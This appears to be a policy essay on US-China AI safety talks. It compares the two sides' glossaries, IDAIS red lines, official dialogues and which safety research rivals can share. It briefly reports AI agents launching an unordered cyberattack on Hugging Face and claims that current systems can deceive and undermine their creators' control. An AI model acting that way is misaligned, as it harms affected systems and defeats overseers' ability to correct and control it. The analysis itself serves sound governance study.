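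The American and Chinese lists of dangers overlap a good deal, even though Washington has taken "safety" out of its institute's name while Beijing keeps the word in its English titles. In September 2026 Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese framework includes all of these dangers.

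### The parallel glossaries

Experts in the unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, ran into problems with vocabulary years before the two governments did. According to a Brookings transcript (2025), participants saw the lack of shared definitions as an obstacle to understanding each other's views precisely. They decided that each team would write its own glossary.

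Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams did not want a "lowest common denominator", so they compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published instead of writing a single agreed text. A definition vague enough for both sides to sign would have hidden the disagreements the exercise was supposed to find. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese glossary team, similarly argues that the apparent consensus at AI conferences conceals competition over how to define the risks.

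Separate definitions also have a drawback, because they commit nobody to anything. The American team warns that its entries are neither official nor authoritative, and several of the Chinese team's entries give that team's own understanding of a term.

Each team published 26 entries in 2024, mostly on weapons, unmanned vehicles and military command. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added another entry in January 2026, apparently for "loss of control", which the Chinese team had just defined. Each team now has 36 entries. None is for "AI safety" or "alignment", although both teams use forms of "alignment" to explain other terms.

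The definitions in this table come from the American glossary, which Brookings (2024) has kept up to date, and from the Chinese team's 2024 and 2025 reports.

| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A situation where people are "unable to direct or oversee" an AI system | A system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
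| AI controllability | The ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" how a system decides and what it produces | People can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate the system, and remain responsible for it |
| Meaningful human control | Informed operators make conscious, lawful decisions about using a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and executing the strike |

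The Chinese and American definitions of "loss of control" differ in a way that could matter in an emergency. The Chinese definition is met by either of two conditions, the first of which is almost the opposite of the working definition of safety. Taken literally, that condition would count a chatbot's invention of a court case as a loss of control. The American definition requires that people be unable to direct or oversee the system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.

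The Hugging Face break-in shows how the two definitions differ. The agents pursued aims that nobody had given them, which is enough to count as loss of control under the Chinese definition. Under the American definition, OpenAI lost control for a few days at most, and arguably not at all.

The Tsinghua CISS entry also covers terrorists using a model to learn how to build a biological weapon, which it treats as a loss of control over dangerous knowledge. Americans would call this misuse, and few American engineers would put it under this heading, because the terrorists are in control of the AI.

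Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If an AI system takes the place of the armed group, an army that plans a drone swarm's mission has overall control of the swarm, but it has effective control of a given strike only if somebody ordered that strike. Political statements about human control rarely make this distinction.

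Li found no established Chinese definition of AI loss of control. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that in the English literature, too, even authors who discuss the subject at length don't first establish what control is. Mueller and Snell tie it to the "setting and getting of goals". Some of the confusion between the two countries therefore comes from missing definitions in both languages rather than from translation.

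The American standard for "controllability" is harder to meet than the Chinese one. It requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions, which researchers often cannot do for a frontier model. The Chinese standard depends more on whether people can step in and stop the system. A developer can usually stop a model running on its own servers, but it cannot stop copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

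Each team's closest match to the working definition appears under a less prominent heading. The American team defines "governability" as designing AI systems to "fulfill their intended functions" while keeping the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch systems off. The Chinese team calls a system reliable if it consistently works in line with its intended goals, and its definition includes some resistance to malicious attack. Scientists looking for a common starting point might do better with these two definitions than with "AI safety", which neither team has defined.

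### Three phrases about human control

In 2026 Xi and Bessent both spoke about keeping people in charge of AI. Their statements would require different things of an AI system, although they sound almost the same.

Xi used the phrase "under human control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where he also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI records. In Washington in September he said that "the development of AI" should always be under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. That wording applies to the people who build AI as much as to any finished system. In Shenzhen the requirement was that AI itself remain under control. The Chinese glossary treats "human control" as another name for controllability. By that definition, a system would need people watching it who have the means and the authority to interrupt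 it.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American glossary separates command, the authority to tell someone what to do, from control, the act of telling them. If Bessent meant "command" in that sense, a person must have final authority but needn't supervise each step. However, Bessent runs the Treasury and probably wasn't using the word in its military sense.

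The understanding he reported after Shenzhen applies only to armed forces. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, because one person approving the launch would satisfy it.

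Suppose a commander sends a squadron of drones to destroy an armoured column. The drones pick their own targets and nobody confirms individual strikes, but an officer can recall them at any time. They are still under human control in Xi's sense, because the officer can stop them. Human judgment is in command, because the commander decided on the attack, and a person was involved in launching the operation. If the drones attack only the kinds of vehicle they were built to attack, they also meet the working definition of safety.

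This squadron would fail the Chinese team's test of meaningful human control, which includes confirmation before a strike. It would also fail the strictest version of Bessent's account if choosing a target counts as a military decision. But the Chinese team says "meaningful human control" is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. China's official 2022 position is more permissive. It describes unacceptable weapons by five features, including no human intervention during the whole mission and no way to stop the weapon once activated. A drone that an officer can recall doesn't have all five. The American directive isn't stricter on this point, since it leaves commanders to decide what level of human judgment is appropriate.

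Civilian systems show the opposite problem, because they can be under human control and still fail the working definition. An operator can switch off a chatbot that invents a court case within seconds, but the chatbot still fails because the definition concerns what a system does rather than what people can do about it. A country could honour all three phrases and still have a lot of unreliable software.

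Sun, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, proposes extending the 2024 principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. He says the definition and scope need more discussion, which could begin in unofficial talks. The understanding reported from Shenzhen seems to go further than Sun's proposal, though without the discussion of scope.

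### Super intelligence or AI

Even the talks have two names. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claims that both presidents agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. Some journalists have accepted the White House's claim without question, including Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

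The Chinese foreign ministry has been more careful. It said it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it did not adopt the term. China's announcements have kept to "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)", and the foreign ministry's spokesman later spoke of an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

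Both names refer to the same talks, and the two governments give them the same tasks, but the choice of name is partly political. Bessent presented the SI dialogue as new and as Trump's initiative. Chinese scholars also use "intergovernmental dialogue" for the Geneva meeting held under Biden, so the Chinese name suggests that the talks have resumed.

Scientists already use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. Yi Zeng, one of CnAISDA's leaders, has said that such a system "will see humans as humans see ants". A scientist who hears that the two countries will discuss SI risks may expect a debate about human extinction, when the officials mean hacking and faulty agents. A promise to keep SI under human control could also seem to be about machines that don't yet exist.

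The abbreviation "SI" can also cause confusion. In the Chinese glossary of 2024, it stands for swarm intelligence, the ability of many simple machines to carry out a complex task together. A warning about an "SI incident" could therefore refer to a chatbot, a hypothetical superhuman machine or a swarm of drones, unless the sender specifies the kind of system.

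## Scientific discussion and government negotiation

In an exchange of findings, each side tells the other what it has learned and asks for no concession in return. American engineers might show Chinese colleagues a better way to test whether a model can break into a power station's network, and the Chinese might describe a test of their own. Neither side has to use what it hears. In a negotiation, each side promises to do or stop doing something on condition that the other gives something in return. The United States might agree to hold back its strongest hacking models for six months if China did the same.

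Negotiators need the authority to make promises and a way to check that the other side keeps its promises. A scientific exchange needs people who have run the tests and can answer questions about them. If one government prepares for an exchange and the other for a negotiation, the talks can achieve nothing even when both act in good faith. By most accounts, something like this happened at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

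### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation of technical experts, according to a July 2026 Brookings commentary by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the team wanted a detailed discussion of the most extreme dangers of AI. The American accounts differ somewhat on the subject of the meeting, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as focused on military uses.

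The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That department doesn't usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The science and industry ministries, the main economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration took part in supporting roles, so the delegation included agencies that knew how to regulate and test AI. American writers tend to leave these agencies out and describe the delegation simply as foreign policy officials.

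Singer says the diplomats wanted the United States to lift its export controls. They objected strongly to American pressure on China's AI industry, including the restrictions on chips. The American experts could explain how a model might help someone make a pathogen, but they were not there to negotiate over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. The Americans also went beyond technical matters by complaining about the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs takes this as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

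Geopolitechs offers a more sympathetic explanation of the Chinese approach, comparing it to the way Beijing used to handle climate talks, as both a technical discussion and a means of steadying the whole relationship. A diplomat with that aim would have found it odd to discuss cooperation on AI without mentioning that one side was trying to cut off the other's supply of AI chips.

Afterwards, the United States called the talks "candid and constructive", China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both said they were interested in continuing. But they issued no joint statement, started no joint project, and still disagreed about who should govern AI. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, which the United States did not endorse.

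In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast transcript, Ryan Hass, a former US official now at Brookings, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. The two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results. If Hass is right, they hardly tried to discuss technical risk, so the meeting is weak evidence that rivals can't do so.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, gives a more favorable view of the meeting, crediting it with producing the two presidents' statement on nuclear weapons six months later. The meeting may have led to the statement, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it, and neither government is known to have published a record of what its delegates said.

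### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists had begun talking before the governments did. In October 2023, four of them convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Two of the four, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

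The dialogues also include participants from outside the United States and China. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner who joined in 2024, work in Canada, and others come from Britain and Singapore. The signatories listed by IDAIS also include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and staff of the AI companies Anthropic, Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five statements.

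| Meeting | Main subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Register powerful models, audit their developers, shut down systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Limits that no AI system should cross | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergencies and proof of safety | An international body, stricter evidence from developers, research funds |
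| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Mandatory safety checks, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems built to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards, improve evaluations |

At Ditchley, the scientists agreed that advanced systems must be "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent", which is close to the working definition of AI safety. They added "appropriate norms and values", which is not. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.)

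The Ditchley group wanted red lines but didn't say what they should be. The Beijing group did, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication and improvement:** people must explicitly approve and assist before any system copies itself or makes itself more capable.
- **Power:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
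- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Most of these lines forbid an ability and not just an action, so they are stricter than the working definition, under which a hacking model is safe as long as it attacks only what its designers want. They are also vague in places. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, but whether it crossed the fourth line depends on what counts as a serious loss, and a regulator would need a figure for that. The scientists saw part of the problem, since they asked for ways to test for each line before any system came close to crossing it, and they put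 the burden of proof on developers.

In Venice the group proposed that a developer with a very capable model submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument backed by evidence that the chance of harm is low. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write these. The group also wanted methods that would let one state check another's claims about AI, and funding to develop them. The Ditchley signatories had already described AI safety as a "global public good" eleven months earlier, but Nathan Gardels, writing in Noema, called the Venice consensus the first of its kind between leading scientists of East and West.

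The Shanghai meeting dealt with deception. Its signatories said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The Beijing meeting sixteen months earlier had treated deception as a red line for future systems.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its participants predicted that, within a year, non-state actors with little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of states. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) adds that they wanted governments to take this as a warning about biological misuse and loss of control. A month later, Bessent gave non-state actors as the reason for official talks. The scientists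 may have influenced him, but Anthropic had announced its Mythos model on 7 April, which probably alarmed scientists and officials alike.

Chinese officials have shown some signs of interest. Scientists met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and the Shanghai discussions, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. The Financial Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, interpreted their presence as "tacit official endorsement". IDAIS reports no similar meeting with serving American officials. Neither government is known to have adopted the five red lines.

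China registers and tests models, as the scientists recommended at Ditchley, but its regulators began building that system before the meeting there, at first mainly to control information online. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how the system grew.

A slow start need not mean failure. Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Pugwash helped prepare several arms control treaties, but the first, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came only in 1963.

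### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began their unofficial dialogue in 2019. It covers AI and national security, so it deals more with war and crises than with whether chatbots work properly. The American participants include Hass and R. David Edelman, who has also worked in the US government. Xiao Qian is among the Chinese participants.

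Neither institution is known to have published the number of meetings or any written rules. One round took place in Munich in February 2025, where the two teams extended their glossaries. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman says that the participants don't speak for their governments, but look for ideas on which official policies might one day overlap. He says the governments keep "total deniability", since officials can truthfully attribute an embarrassing proposal to the professors who thought of it.

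Edelman argues that governments need this kind of help because officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of every question. He also says that the dialogue rests on shared interests rather than trust, and that the Chinese participants turned out to worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Hass describes progress as "jagged" because some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then one achieves a good deal.

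The organisers mainly claim that the dialogue has lasted seven years, through bad periods in US-China relations, and that it has taken up questions before either government had a settled position. Outsiders can confirm the first claim but little of the second. The privacy that lets participants speak freely also hides any evidence that they influenced anyone. Hass and Edelman don't credit the dialogue with any specific government decision, and its most visible result is the glossaries.

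### What official talks are for

Sheehan, a colleague of Singer's at Carnegie, calls his model "AI safety in parallel". Each government takes the precautions it thinks necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. They talk to learn better methods and to find out what the other side is doing. Sheehan doesn't expect them to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they take some danger very seriously, the Americans can't simply believe them, but a long conversation will usually show whether the officials have thought hard about it. Binding agreements would be a bonus. He admits that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

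Parallel action works well for some precautions and badly for others. If an American developer tests whether its model might damage the computers of the banks that use it, the United States benefits even if no Chinese developer runs such a test. Holding back a powerful model for six months is harder, because a rival can use the time to catch up. Each government might refuse to wait alone even if it would prefer that both wait.

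In other cases, a government would take a precaution if it knew that its rival was doing so too, and information may be enough without any promise. Sheehan makes this point when he warns that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none. But if each side would be tempted to cheat even when the other kept its word, they also need a commitment that both can check.

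In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from government agencies meet regularly to compare methods for a short list of risks. Agreed red lines and limits on releasing models would have to wait until the two sides had built some trust. Their agenda comes from Christina Knight and Singer, who want the talks to establish "a shared understanding of risk" and the best ways of reducing it. This understanding matters because officials who don't believe in a danger will see little point in testing for it.

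The presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is an example of an understanding reached through such talks without a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Officials negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each country had its own reasons for following it. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen summit may be similar, although no published text confirms it.

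Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more ambitious agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The best argument for this is that some precautions only make sense if both sides take them. But Beijing has little reason to accept limits that seem heavier on its side, and the verification methods that the scientists asked for in Venice are still at the research stage. Trump was also doubtful in May, when he told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but by November he was promising joint guardrails.

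Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis management mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines for activities such as AI-assisted cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that this was too much to expect in the next phase. They were partly wrong, because by late September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, which is one piece of a crisis mechanism, though without any red lines.

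Chinese authors disagree among themselves about as much as the Americans do. AI Safety in China collected several of their views after the Beijing summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. Both sides would share incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming experience, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance systems that the United States had designed alone. She is asking for equal standing, not chips or tariff cuts, so her demand fits an exchange of findings. It rules out talks in which Chinese officials are only there to learn from Americans. It could also slow the exchange if each side waits to see whether the other has shared enough. Sheehan avoids part of this problem by saying that Americans can learn from China's experience of registering and testing models.

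Xiao considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow exchanges on shared risks. This puts her closer to MacCarthy and Schonander than to Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two governments to agree on red lines, which would require negotiation. He would later bring in Britain, France and Russia.

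In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how independent checkers could test a system without seeing its parameters or its developer's trade secrets. Scientists could do this work as an exchange, without promises from either side. If they succeeded, government negotiators would have a way to check promises that they can't check now.

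### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. Singer wants the United States to reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024.

Sheehan thinks it would fail because AI safety is a difficult problem that keeps changing, and people make progress on it only if they want to solve it and keep at it for years. A government that tests its models as a favour to another will do it half-heartedly. He says the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want from the talks.

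The exchange would also be hard to police. China could count the chips as they arrived, but the United States would have to judge whether Chinese developers were testing their models properly, which is difficult even from inside a company. The United States could stop further sales if it thought China had broken the agreement, but it couldn't take back the chips already in Chinese data centres. Those chips would help Chinese developers train more powerful models, which would need better safeguards.

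Sheehan's argument is weaker for promises that outsiders can check. China could, for example, promise to report serious incidents within a day, and its officials could keep that promise even if they cared nothing about AI safety. One could also reasonably argue that China will lose interest in talks if it gets nothing from them while the export controls tighten.

A government that cooperates in exchange for concessions can stop cooperating when the concessions change. If China reported incidents in return for chips, every new chip rule would give it a reason to stop reporting, probably at a time when relations were already bad. This seems a better reason to reject such a trade than the fear that the cooperation would be half-hearted, because it applies even to promises that are easy to check.

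The United States could misuse safety talks too, by pressing China to restrict its open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against this. Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, and the Trump administration itself encourages open models. Cai similarly worries that governments will use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

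Keeping chips out of the talks doesn't require anyone to relax the controls. McGuire wants to tighten the controls and leave them out of the AI dialogue, and he argues that even tighter controls would not prevent cooperation on safety. Events in November 2026 gave his argument some support, since the Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI despite the new chip rule. Bessent told CNBC after the summit that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff reported. However, a general promise to cooperate is easy to make, and it is not yet clear whether technical work will survive the dispute.

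### Who attends, who leads and what stays private

In Geneva, the Americans brought experts to a meeting that the diplomats had not prepared properly. The 2026 talks, by contrast, have had plenty of political attention, but neither government has said which specialists would do the technical work.

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. Commenting on the rumour, Triolo said political authority is useful only if both sides also send people with "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". His point also applies to Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who ended up leading the first session. Both mainly handle finance and trade, so they could order an exchange of testing methods but would probably need specialists to conduct it.

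Companies hold much of that expertise. Singer advises the US government to work closely with frontier developers, partly so that its delegates don't give away secrets by accident, while remembering that the companies have their own interests. Edelman points out that in UN usage "intergovernmental" generally means companies are not invited, and Beijing uses that word for these talks. Developers could still brief their own governments' delegates beforehand and meet each other in unofficial dialogues, as people from Anthropic and Chinese AI companies have done at IDAIS.

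*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to treat meetings as a joint search for the truth and to avoid the habits of negotiation. It recommends confidentiality about who said what, for example under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It also suggests publishing a summary afterwards. Fynn Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. Those dialogues broadly follow this pattern, with scientists debating in private and then signing a public statement.

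Official specialists could similarly keep their discussions private and publish an agreed summary listing the agencies that took part. Even a short agreed text would have prevented the confusion over military AI after the Shenzhen summit.

Guest and colleagues also suggest meeting in a fairly neutral country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and inviting people from other countries so that the event feels less like a contest between the United States and China. The 2024 talks were held in Geneva, and the neutral location wasn't enough. Including third countries might help more in unofficial meetings than in the government dialogue, where their presence could make it harder to discuss sensitive tests.

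The presidents listen to the trade officials in charge, but these officials also have a lot to bargain with. In November 2026 they were dealing with tariffs, chips and critical minerals, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. They could easily add a promise about AI to such a list.

Negotiators could also easily neglect AI in favour of simpler subjects. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, as saying that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might want quick results. It also reported that the new US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November and planned a meeting of its agricultural working group. There is no known working group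 for AI.

Setting up a separate group of specialists would be the simplest way to separate AI from trade without removing Bessent and He. The specialists would have their own agenda and dates, and would report to the two men without sitting in on the tariff talks. Chinese delegates would still want to complain about chips, but they could do so in the trade meetings. The Geneva talks included no other meeting where they could raise the issue. If the tariff talks go badly around the end of the trade truce in January, it should become clear fairly quickly whether a meeting on AI testing can go ahead without them.

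## What safety knowledge rivals can share

If American and Chinese specialists meet to compare test methods, as Bessent proposed in November 2026, each delegation will have to decide beforehand what it can tell the other. This will be difficult because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable, and a test that shows whether a model is dangerous also shows what it can do.

### How safety work can help a rival

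Suppose an AI agent has to complete fifty steps to finish a job, and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability q, and the mistakes are independent, it finishes the job with probability q⁵⁰. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. If safety researchers halve the error rate to 1% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. That improvement would help an agent that breaks into computer networks just as much as one that books travel.

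*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls such side effects "capability externalities". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the models more useful.

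Sharing tests causes a different problem. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A tester who explains a new elicitation technique to a rival may therefore help that rival improve its own models. Even if the tester shares no techniques, a good test of a dangerous ability lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it.

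Some safety methods have fewer side effects. *Topics for Track IIs*, a 2024 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends discussing ways to detect abnormal behaviour, to stop systems from seeking excessive influence and to keep several AI systems safe when they interact. An alarm that goes off when an agent opens the wrong file doesn't make the agent more capable, but it could lead an army to use an agent it would otherwise have thought too risky.

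### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may advance AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
- It may help the rival catch up with the leader.
- It may reveal secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what a hacking model could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
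- It may give one side a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

They then judge how far each risk applies to four kinds of research.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
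| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a rule about when a developer must stop and add safeguards. Sharing them carries the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, neither side is likely to learn much from them. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies tend to push for international standards that suit them.

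Verification means checking a claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular set of data, verification confirms or refutes this, while an evaluation might try to discover what the data were. The two sides can agree in advance what to check, which limits what an inspector learns. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

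Some risk remains, since an inspector who comes to a data centre to count chips may also see how the owner protects it. A partner could also build a hidden flaw into a verification tool to make cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them. A bigger drawback is that many of the methods don't work yet. Engineers can prove mathematically that some small programs meet their specifications, but they can't do this for a language model.

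Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Sharing chips is risky because a partner could use them to train a harmful model, but software for running tests is much less sensitive. Britain's AI Safety Institute and a Singaporean foundation have each published a testing package, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a joint trial.

Bessent offered to exchange evaluation methods, which is one of the two riskier areas, but the risk depends heavily on what a test is for. Testing whether a model invents facts requires no secrets, while testing whether it can help make a nerve agent requires dangerous knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues also see little risk in studying the theory of evaluation, or in testing the monitoring systems around a model instead of the model.

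They rate no risk above moderate and say that governments needn't avoid the two riskier areas. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the benefits. A government would need to weigh both, since a protocol that both countries already follow is almost free of risk but may not change anything. All 22 authors work at Western institutions. Chinese authors might have added other risks, such as Washington using what it learned about Chinese models to justify new export controls.

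### What researchers already publish together

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors, according to publication data in a paper by Bucknall and colleagues. It has kept that position, although the data exclude 2023 and 2024 as incomplete. Most American papers on AI safety, though, have no foreign co-author.

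These figures show that the two countries can share a good deal of safety research openly. They are weaker evidence about the current dialogue, because they end before the two governments began discussing AI at summits. In addition, universities publish what they consider fit for the public, whereas a government institute would be exchanging information it normally keeps private.

Joint research can also advance AI in general. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. This was a major advance for the whole field, including American companies. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rival might still worry about research that also helps the rival.

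### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Another way to choose subjects is to look for worries that both countries have already put in writing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and the technical reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages.

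They marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI, 241 in the Chinese documents and 189 in the American ones. They then rated the overlap between the two countries' views on each subject as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different ideas or priorities. Two authors rated each subject separately and then settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often their initial ratings agreed, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

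The United States and China overlapped strongly on only two risks, which were poor reliability and users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with. They also agreed that AI can help with safety, for example by spotting cyberattacks, and that governments should consult companies and experts. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous abilities, testing and red teaming, and weak on privacy, legal liability and what developers must disclose.

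The result on reliability matters most for the narrow definition of AI safety. The US standards agency defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry uses the word in much the same way. So officials in both countries already largely share the idea that a system should do what it is designed to do, though they often don't call this safety. MacCarthy and Schonander, in their Brookings commentary, also include reliability failures in their short list of topics for the talks.

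The agreement on dangerous abilities is more superficial. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would add to what a would-be poisoner could find online. A model that refuses every question on a list of forbidden subjects would pass the Chinese test but might fail the American one if a patient chemist could get the same help through a series of innocent-looking questions. The two countries could easily miss this difference if they compared their results for "chemical risk".

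Siddiqui and colleagues make four recommendations:

- The two governments should discuss which dangerous abilities to test for, what results should count as unacceptable, and how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies should discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products, leaving out national security.
- Companies should work together on labelling AI-generated content, so that people can trace where it came from.
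- Unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as registering models or using AI to test other AI.

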